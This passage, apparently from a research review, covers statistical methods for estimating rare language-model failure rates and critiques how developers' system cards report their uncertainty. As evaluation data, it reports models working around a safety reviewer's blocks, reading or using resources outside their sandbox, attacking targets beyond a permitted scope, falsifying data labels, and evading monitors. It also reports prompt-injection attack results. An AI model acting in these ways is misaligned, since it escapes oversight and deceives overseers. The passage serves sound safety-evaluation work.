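If 2% of test queries are above τ, this gives an 87% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will be too. The forecasts agreed well with the results when 30% of the 7,725 rewrites served as the test set and the other 70% as the deployment set. But the split was random, so different rewrites of the same request appeared in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to forecast than new requests.

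The formula also gives a forecast of zero whenever τ is above the highest estimate in the test. If none of about 2,300 independent test queries exceeds τ, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of queries above τ is 0.13%, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds τ could be as high as 73%. This bound accounts for the limited number of test queries, but not for errors in their estimated probabilities.

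### Extrapolating from common failures

Another approach measures the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolates it back to the tested model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a family of distributions in which raising a setting, α, makes failures more common. ALE chooses one value of α with a scan that needs no labels, then labels 1,024 responses drawn at that value.

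The method needs both the failure rate at the chosen setting and its slope. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of their log-probabilities, weighted by how often each response occurs. The evaluator can therefore estimate the slope s from the sampled failures alone. For a target setting β, the extrapolated rate is

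P̂(β) = P̂(α)e^(−(α − β)ŝ).

The evaluation estimated 41 rates at which versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of an independent direct count. With the same 1,024 labels per target, direct sampling would have found no failures for 30 of 49 short-code targets.

The labelled responses also provide an importance-sampling estimate, so the study shows how two different assumptions fail. The extrapolation assumes that log P(α) follows a straight line, whereas importance sampling assumes instead that the sample contains the failures that matter for the tested model. The table shows five of the twelve targets that involved whole functions. A ratio of 1 means the estimate agrees with the direct count, and the brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals.

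| Direct count | Direct failures whose code also appeared among the more common failures | Extrapolated / direct | Reweighted / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 (0.75–2.31) | 0.013 (0.008–0.020) |
| 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 0.86 (0.38–2.42) | 11 (0.19–52) |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 (0.06–0.26) | 0.041 (0.021–0.091) |
| 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 (3.22–8.20) | 1.32 (0.85–2.11) |
| 37 in 5,120 | 100% | 1.21 (0.85–1.76) | 0.94 (0.66–1.36) |

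In the first row, the reweighted estimate is too low by a factor of 77, and even the top of its interval is too low by a factor of 50. In the second row, one rare failure with a very large weight makes the reweighted estimate too high. The extrapolated estimates avoided the largest errors, but their intervals contained the direct count for only seven of the twelve targets, compared with ten for the reweighted estimates.

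A small change in the second distribution can make the sample miss an important failure. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues raised the setting slightly, and one reweighted estimate became 283 times too low. One response had supplied 99.1% of the estimate at the previous setting, and the new sample did not include it.

The extrapolation error has two parts. Sampling error comes from the failure count and the estimated slope, and it shrinks as the evaluator labels more responses. Curvature error arises because the true curve is not straight. If the slope changes by at most C per unit of α, curvature adds at most C(α − β)²/2 to the error in the logarithm. In one of the examples, which extrapolates over 5.5 units, a change in slope of 0.1 per unit could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5, however many responses the evaluator labels.

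The study's 95% bands for its extrapolated lines account only for sampling error, not for curvature or the uncertainty in choosing the setting. The curvature at the measured setting can be estimated, but that estimate does not show how the line bends between there and the target.

The method gives no estimate when more than half the labelled responses are failures. Without that rule, it would have overestimated two further rates by factors of 11 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after they had the direct counts for those two rates, so the success in 37 of 41 cases may somewhat overstate how well the method would work on new models.

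### Reaching rare failures in stages

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began work on estimating such low probabilities for language models in 2024. They estimate how often a model chooses a particular token (a word or part of a word) when the input is random and the model always chooses its most probable next token. Some of their estimators use importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n samples into n² combinations.

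*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares these methods on small models, for tokens with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The input searches often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so they gave estimates of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent.

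The paper adds a method based on splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. At each stage, the method keeps the 40% of simulated activations closest to producing the token, then generates new ones from them. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the final probability, so reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages. With 2,000 independent activations per stage, the relative standard error would be about 13%.

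The actual errors were much larger, with standard deviations across tokens of at least 0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of four) for the methods compared. Repeated runs for the same token varied much less, so an interval based on them would be narrow but often centred on the wrong value. Much of the remaining error comes from the assumed distribution of activations, which is the same in every run.

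Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to complete responses. Their method requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. They tested ten open-weight models for extremely long or repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long responses only. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

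That number limits the precision. Suppose an evaluator estimates a failure rate of 1% using two stages of 100 evaluations, keeping a tenth at each stage. Even if all evaluations were independent, the relative standard error would be 42%, compared with 70% for 200 direct samples. The advantage over direct sampling grows for rarer failures, but each additional stage adds error.

The prompts come from an artificial distribution, created by using another language model to convert random numbers into text. Changing that model changes the prompts and can change the estimated probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat them as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

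Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use simulation chains to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read, or text with an unusually high or low probability. Each step of a chain cuts a story at some point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual stories. They combine chains that favour unusual stories to different degrees, then reweight the stories to recover their original probabilities. They use bootstrap intervals for these estimates and Wilson intervals for direct samples.

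Successive stories in a chain share much of their text, so they are not independent. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.99 that decays geometrically with distance, 10,000 steps give only as much information about the average as 50 independent samples. Resampling the steps individually in a bootstrap would then give an interval about 14 times too narrow. Resampling long blocks or whole chains avoids this error, but cannot account for kinds of story that no chain has reached.

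### Penalising underestimates

Choosing among these methods depends partly on whether underestimates matter more than overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* scores an estimate p of a true rate q with the penalty

q^(α−2) ∫ (t − q)t^(−α) dt,

where the integral runs from q to p. (This α is unrelated to the setting in ALE.) The factor in front makes the same relative error cost the same at every rate. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs as much as one ten times too high. With α = 2 it costs 4.8 times as much, and with α = 3 it costs 100 times as much. The paper also adds a small constant to t inside the power, so that an estimate of zero has a large but finite penalty.

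With α = 1.5, the splitting method scored better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and about equally on the third. With α = 2, the ranking reversed because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, which protected it from the heavier penalty on underestimates.

According to the paper, the penalty gives no incentive to misstate a rate. This is true if q is known, but when q is uncertain, the report with the lowest expected penalty depends on α. Suppose the uncertainty about q is lognormal, with a 95% probability that q lies within a factor of ten of its median. The best report is then the median when α = 1.5, twice the median when α = 2, and 7.9 times the median when α = 3. The last figure has a 96% probability of exceeding the true rate, so it works more like an upper bound than a best estimate.

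## How evaluation reports state the uncertainty of rare events

To calculate an interval for a rare failure rate, a reader needs the number of failures, the number of trials and a definition of one trial. Developers do not always publish all three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards), gives exact counts for some results and only percentages for others, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

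### Margins that pass 100%

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 300 election-related requests that break its usage policy, and reports that 99.67% ± 0.66% of the responses were harmless. This corresponds to one harmful response, and the ± 0.66% is a 95% margin from Student's t. The upper end of the interval is 100.33%, which is impossible. The lower end is more misleading because it implies a failure rate of at most 0.99%, while the exact 95% interval for one failure in 300 responses is 0.008% to 1.84%. A model that fails 1% of the time, just outside Anthropic's interval, would produce at most one harmful response in 20% of such tests.

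Calculations by McGrath and Burke show how quickly the textbook confidence interval becomes unreliable as failures become rarer. They use a test of 600 trials, the size the usual formula gives for a margin of 4 percentage points at an assumed rate of 50%. The interval covers the true rate 93% of the time when that rate is 1%, but only 45% of the time when it is 0.1% and 6% when it is 0.01%.

Anthropic's tables give perfect scores without a margin of error. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, gave no harmful responses in the election test, and its score appears as 100%. If it answered each prompt once, the 95% interval for its failure rate still extends to 1.2%. The later model's result differs by only one response, but its score is shown with a margin.

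Without a margin of error, readers also can't always tell how small a test was. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% ± 14% of extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, which implies a test of about 50 conversations. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on this test, with no margin reported, when given the instructions that Anthropic's consumer app adds. If that score also came from 50 conversations, a failure rate of 7% would be compatible with it.

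### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, are easier to interpret. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different scenario. If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 0.009% to 0.26%.

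The attempts were probably not independent. Five attempts succeeded against another model, Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the chance of all five falling in one scenario would be 1 in 38,416. For the share of scenarios in which Fable 5.1 is vulnerable, the relevant count is 2 of 14, which gives an exact interval of 1.8% to 43%. Anthropic publishes both counts, so readers can choose the one that fits their question. It also treats the difference between two and five successes as noise, which is reasonable because if seven successes fell at random between two models, one model would have two or fewer 45% of the time.

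In a test of browser agents with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. The 95% upper bound is 2.7% of scenarios. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent would give 0.27%. The card reports the counts but not the bound.

Other figures are too vague to calculate a confidence interval from. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic found the model working around restrictions in "less than 0.01%" of completions. This is the share that the monitor detected, not an upper confidence bound on the true share. If the monitor missed half the cases, the true share could be almost 0.02%. An outside partner saw the model read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment for the test, in "one of thousands of trials". The estimated rate is 0.05% if that means 2,000 trials and 0.011% if it means 9,000.

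The size of a test also matters for deliberate behaviour, because a model could misbehave so rarely that the test would probably miss it. Anthropic therefore asked models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In three settings where the prompt supplied neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for producing it, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples. A model that followed the instruction would have taken it about 40 times, so Mythos 5.1 clearly did not follow it. But the upper bound on its rate is 0.075%, and a model that acted once in 100,000 samples would go unnoticed in 96% of such tests. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of investigations.

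News coverage can rank models by their failure percentages. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If we treat the test as 1,800 independent scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for Mythos 5.2 is 2.4% to 4.0%. Mythos 5.2 is therefore clearly better than Mythos 5.1 on this test, but the data do not show a clear difference between it and Opus 5.5.

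### The 0.0% result for GPT-6 Astra

Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 0.0% result from OpenAI's card as an example of developers measuring rare failures by direct sampling. The test concerns Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands from a coding agent. Each run starts just after Auto-review has refused a command, and the agent fails if it retries something similar or works around the block. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, while Astra failed in none.

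OpenAI's description of the test omits the number of runs, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol imply a minimum. That model exploited gaps in the Auto-review setup in 0.3% of its runs. A single case in 285 or fewer runs would round to at least 0.4%, so it had at least 286 runs. If Astra also had at least 286 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is at most 1.04%. This supports the conclusion that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that its failure rate is close to zero.

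Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate". In their main example, a model typically has no failures in 2,000 runs before security training and none in 2,000 runs after it. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.15% both times, so the test cannot show whether the training helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the training helped.

Rounding causes another problem in OpenAI's table of harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces. Seven of Astra's entries are 0.0%, without counts or intervals. An entry of 0.0% could mean no failures, or one failure in more than 2,000 trials. Astra's rate of service disruption rises from 0.0% to 0.3% when it is given a policy on when to ask for approval. The policy may have caused the increase, but one failure in about 300 trials would also give 0.3%.

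In one test in the card, Astra never attacked a decoy system planted near a very difficult hacking task, and OpenAI cautions that this does not show how the model would behave in other settings. OpenAI's launch page describes what appears to be the same test in one sentence, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The card's warning is sound, but it covers only the difference between test and deployment, not the uncertainty from a limited number of runs.

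The card's most informative results include counts. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and used a monitor to grade misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The exact confidence intervals for these rates are 0.043% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.106% to 0.169% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a level-4 flag, which puts the upper bound on each model's level-4 rate at about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

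Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It found no falsification in 20,000 runs in which the prompt included an explanation of the harm that false labels would cause. At the original rate, those 20,000 runs would have contained about 34 falsifications, so the explanation clearly reduced falsification. Apollo still considers the low rates weak evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra's reasoning often included suspicions that it was being tested.

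The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises and counted the runs in which it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The exact 95% confidence interval for the second result is 0.05% to 1.4%. OpenAI did not print intervals for these results, but readers can calculate them from the counts.

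For some risks, there is no count of failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that affect their behaviour widely) that nobody has noticed. This judgement rests on four claims, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training process and the alignment assessment. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons, but they add less if one model could fool several of them in the same way, for example by recognising tests. A confidence interval for a failure rate does not capture this uncertainty.

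### Kaur's review and reporting template

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm. None of the nine described how strongly the outcomes depended on one another. The review is preliminary and predates the two September cards, which contain several such counts. Most of these counts concern attacks on agents, simulated deployment or work by outside testers, while harmful answers to ordinary requests still appear mainly as percentages.

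Kaur proposes a 22-field template for every clean result and argues that a laboratory already has the data for all the fields. This is true of the first two rows below but much less true of the others.

| Fields in the template | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Harm category, test procedure, trial unit, trials, failures, responses per prompt | Existing records |
| Exact upper bound | A short calculation |
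| Smallest difference worth detecting, power, required strength of evidence | Decisions before the test, including the relative costs of releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one |
| Correlation within groups of prompts, effective sample size, adjusted bound | Earlier data or an assumed correlation, if failures are few |
| How often the procedure finds harm in dangerous and in acceptable models | Reference models that resemble the tested one |
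| Similarity to deployment prompts, consistency under rewording, resistance to new attacks | More tests and a sample of real traffic |

Kaur acknowledges some of these difficulties, including the lack of a large public collection of real attacks. A report could still publish the first two rows immediately, which would be enough for readers to check the basic interval. If the harder fields were left blank, readers could at least see which assumptions nobody has tested.

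Reports that follow the template also state the strongest claim the test supports. If that claim rests on one of Kaur's likelihood ratios, the report should name the two failure rates compared, because the strength of the evidence depends on them. The upper bound doesn't require choosing two rates to compare. For harms so rare that no feasible test could provide the required evidence, Kaur wants the report to state this and name the other evidence it relies on.

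Kaur argues that existing oversight does not fill the gap. Kaur examined the evaluation work of METR (an independent evaluator) and the UK AI Security Institute, as well as Anthropic's safety commitments, and found that they address whether safe behaviour holds up against new attacks more directly than whether samples are large enough or prompts are representative. Kaur attributes this to a lack of field-wide standards. One proposed reform is to register the harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule before testing.

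### Choosing what to print

A registered plan should also specify whether the report will use one-sided bounds or two-sided intervals. Kaur gives a one-sided bound of 0.57% for 0 failures in 520, but a two-sided interval with an upper limit of 3.09% for the 4 failing prompts in 328 from the Claude 2 card. The one-sided bound for the second result would be 2.8%. Both calculations are correct, but the template specifies only an exact upper bound "at 95%", which readers could interpret either way.

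A one-sided upper bound suits a release decision but gives no lower limit. The two-sided interval for Apollo's 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs starts at 0.10%, which is evidence that the behaviour is not vanishingly rare. Reports can compromise by printing the two-sided exact interval for every count and stating that its upper end is a 97.5% upper bound. After a test with no failures, this limit is 23% higher than the one-sided 95% bound, but using the same method for every count removes the temptation to change methods after seeing the result.

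Exact binomial intervals suit counts from independent trials because they remain valid when the count is zero and never extend above 100%. Many published scores are more complicated. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and the score is an average over 24 tasks with different numbers of attempts. No binomial formula applies to this average, so Anthropic uses a bootstrap that gives each task equal weight. The report needs to include what the bootstrap resampled. Resampling attempts, as Anthropic does, measures uncertainty about these 24 tasks but not about other tasks of the same kind.

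A logarithmic scale suits ratios better. OpenAI reports that Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two sets of flags are independent, a 95% interval calculated on the log scale runs from 30% to 69% fewer. A log axis also separates rates of 0.1% and 0.001%, which look identical on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. It cannot show zero, so a result of zero failures must appear as an upper limit. But a drop from 0.001% to 0.0001% looks as large on a log axis as one from 10% to 1%, although it prevents far fewer failures, so a report that uses one should also give the expected number of failures.

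Reporting a quantile can make the same data look different. In OpenAI's simulation, about 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks were at severity level 3 or above, so its 99.9th percentile is level 3. Astra's share is 0.063%, so its 99.9th percentile is at most level 2. The intervals given earlier support both percentiles, because Sol's lies entirely above 0.1% and Astra's entirely below it. "The 99.9th percentile fell by at least one level" is easy to understand, but, as with whole-number judge scores, the rate at or above each level is more informative. A quantile is more useful for a continuous measure such as financial loss, where any single threshold would be arbitrary.

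### Twenty clean categories

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 categories of harmful request, with 10,000 independent responses in each, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate for any one category is 0.030%. At that rate, a million queries like those tested in that category would produce 300 failures on average, and the count would exceed about 328 one time in twenty.

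The 95% applies to each bound separately. If every true rate were just above 0.030%, each category would have a 5% chance of a clean result and so of a bound that is too low. With independent categories, at least one bound would be too low 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 categories, which leaves 0.25% for each. The bound becomes

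−ln(0.05/20)/10,000 = 0.060%.

With at least 95% confidence, all 20 failure rates are below 0.060%. A million queries from any mix of the 20 categories would then produce at most 599 failures on average.

The joint bound is only twice the separate one and grows slowly with the number of categories, reaching 0.076% for 100 categories. A report therefore loses little precision by using the joint bound when it claims that the model is safe in every category, or when readers will look for the worst one. An expert who decided before the test to consider only biological weapons can use the separate bound. The correction also depends on which claims are grouped together, so a developer could make it smaller by splitting one report into several.

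A test with no failures in any category allows an even tighter joint bound. Let S be the sum of the 20 failure rates. The chance of no failures is at most e^(−10,000S), so the 95% upper bound on S is 0.030%. No single rate can exceed the sum, so this bound holds for all 20 rates at once. The evaluator must choose this method in advance, because a failure in any category raises the bound for all of them. One failure raises it to 0.047%, and two raise it to 0.063%, which is above the Bonferroni bound for a category with no failures. The method also requires independence between categories, which the Bonferroni correction does not.

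The bound on the sum gives an average rate of at most 0.0015% if all categories are equally common.

| Claim with 95% confidence | Upper bound | Failures allowed per million queries, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One category chosen in advance | 0.030% | 300 |
| Every category, with Bonferroni correction | 0.060% | 599 |
| Average over 20 equally common categories | 0.0015% | 15 |

The bound applies only to queries in the tested categories, which may be a small part of all use. If a category accounts for one query in 1,000, a million ordinary queries contain about 1,000 from it, and a separate bound of 0.03% for that category corresponds to an average of at most 0.3 failures. Counting responses as independent when they are not makes the bound too low. If the 10,000 responses came from 1,000 prompts, with ten responses each, and each prompt either always or never caused a failure, the bound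 would be 0.30%, or 3,000 failures per million queries in the category.

A serious objection to publishing upper bounds on failure rates is that readers may treat them as estimates. Someone who reads "up to 300 failures per million" may expect about 300, although a model with a tenth of that rate would pass the same test 74% of the time. Bounds can also mislead in comparisons, because a larger test with no failures gives a lower bound even if the model is no safer. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker failed in all 369 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered, and a stronger attacker failed in all 2,826. Assuming independent requests, the upper bounds are 0.81% and 0.11%, so the model appears safer against the stronger attacker only because it answered more requests.

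Omitting the bound would be worse, since readers would then see only a zero. A report can reduce the confusion by printing the counts beside the bound and explaining that the bound does not predict the number of failures. For the 20 categories, it could print:

> In each of 20 categories, the model answered 10,000 separately written prompts once. The judge flagged none of the responses. With 95% joint confidence, the failure rate is below 0.060% in every category (exact binomial bounds, Bonferroni correction). A million similar queries could produce up to about 600 failures on average. The actual number may be far lower, but this test does not estimate it. The bounds assume that prompts are independent and that the judge misses no failures.

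The same results also permit a much more flattering summary:

> In 200,000 tests across 20 categories of harm, the model produced no harmful responses (0.0%). We are 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.0015%.

The second version is correct only for the average over equally common categories, but it omits this qualification. A model that fails in 0.03% of responses in one category and never in the other 19 has exactly this average, so applying the figure to the dangerous category would understate its failure rate by a factor of 20.
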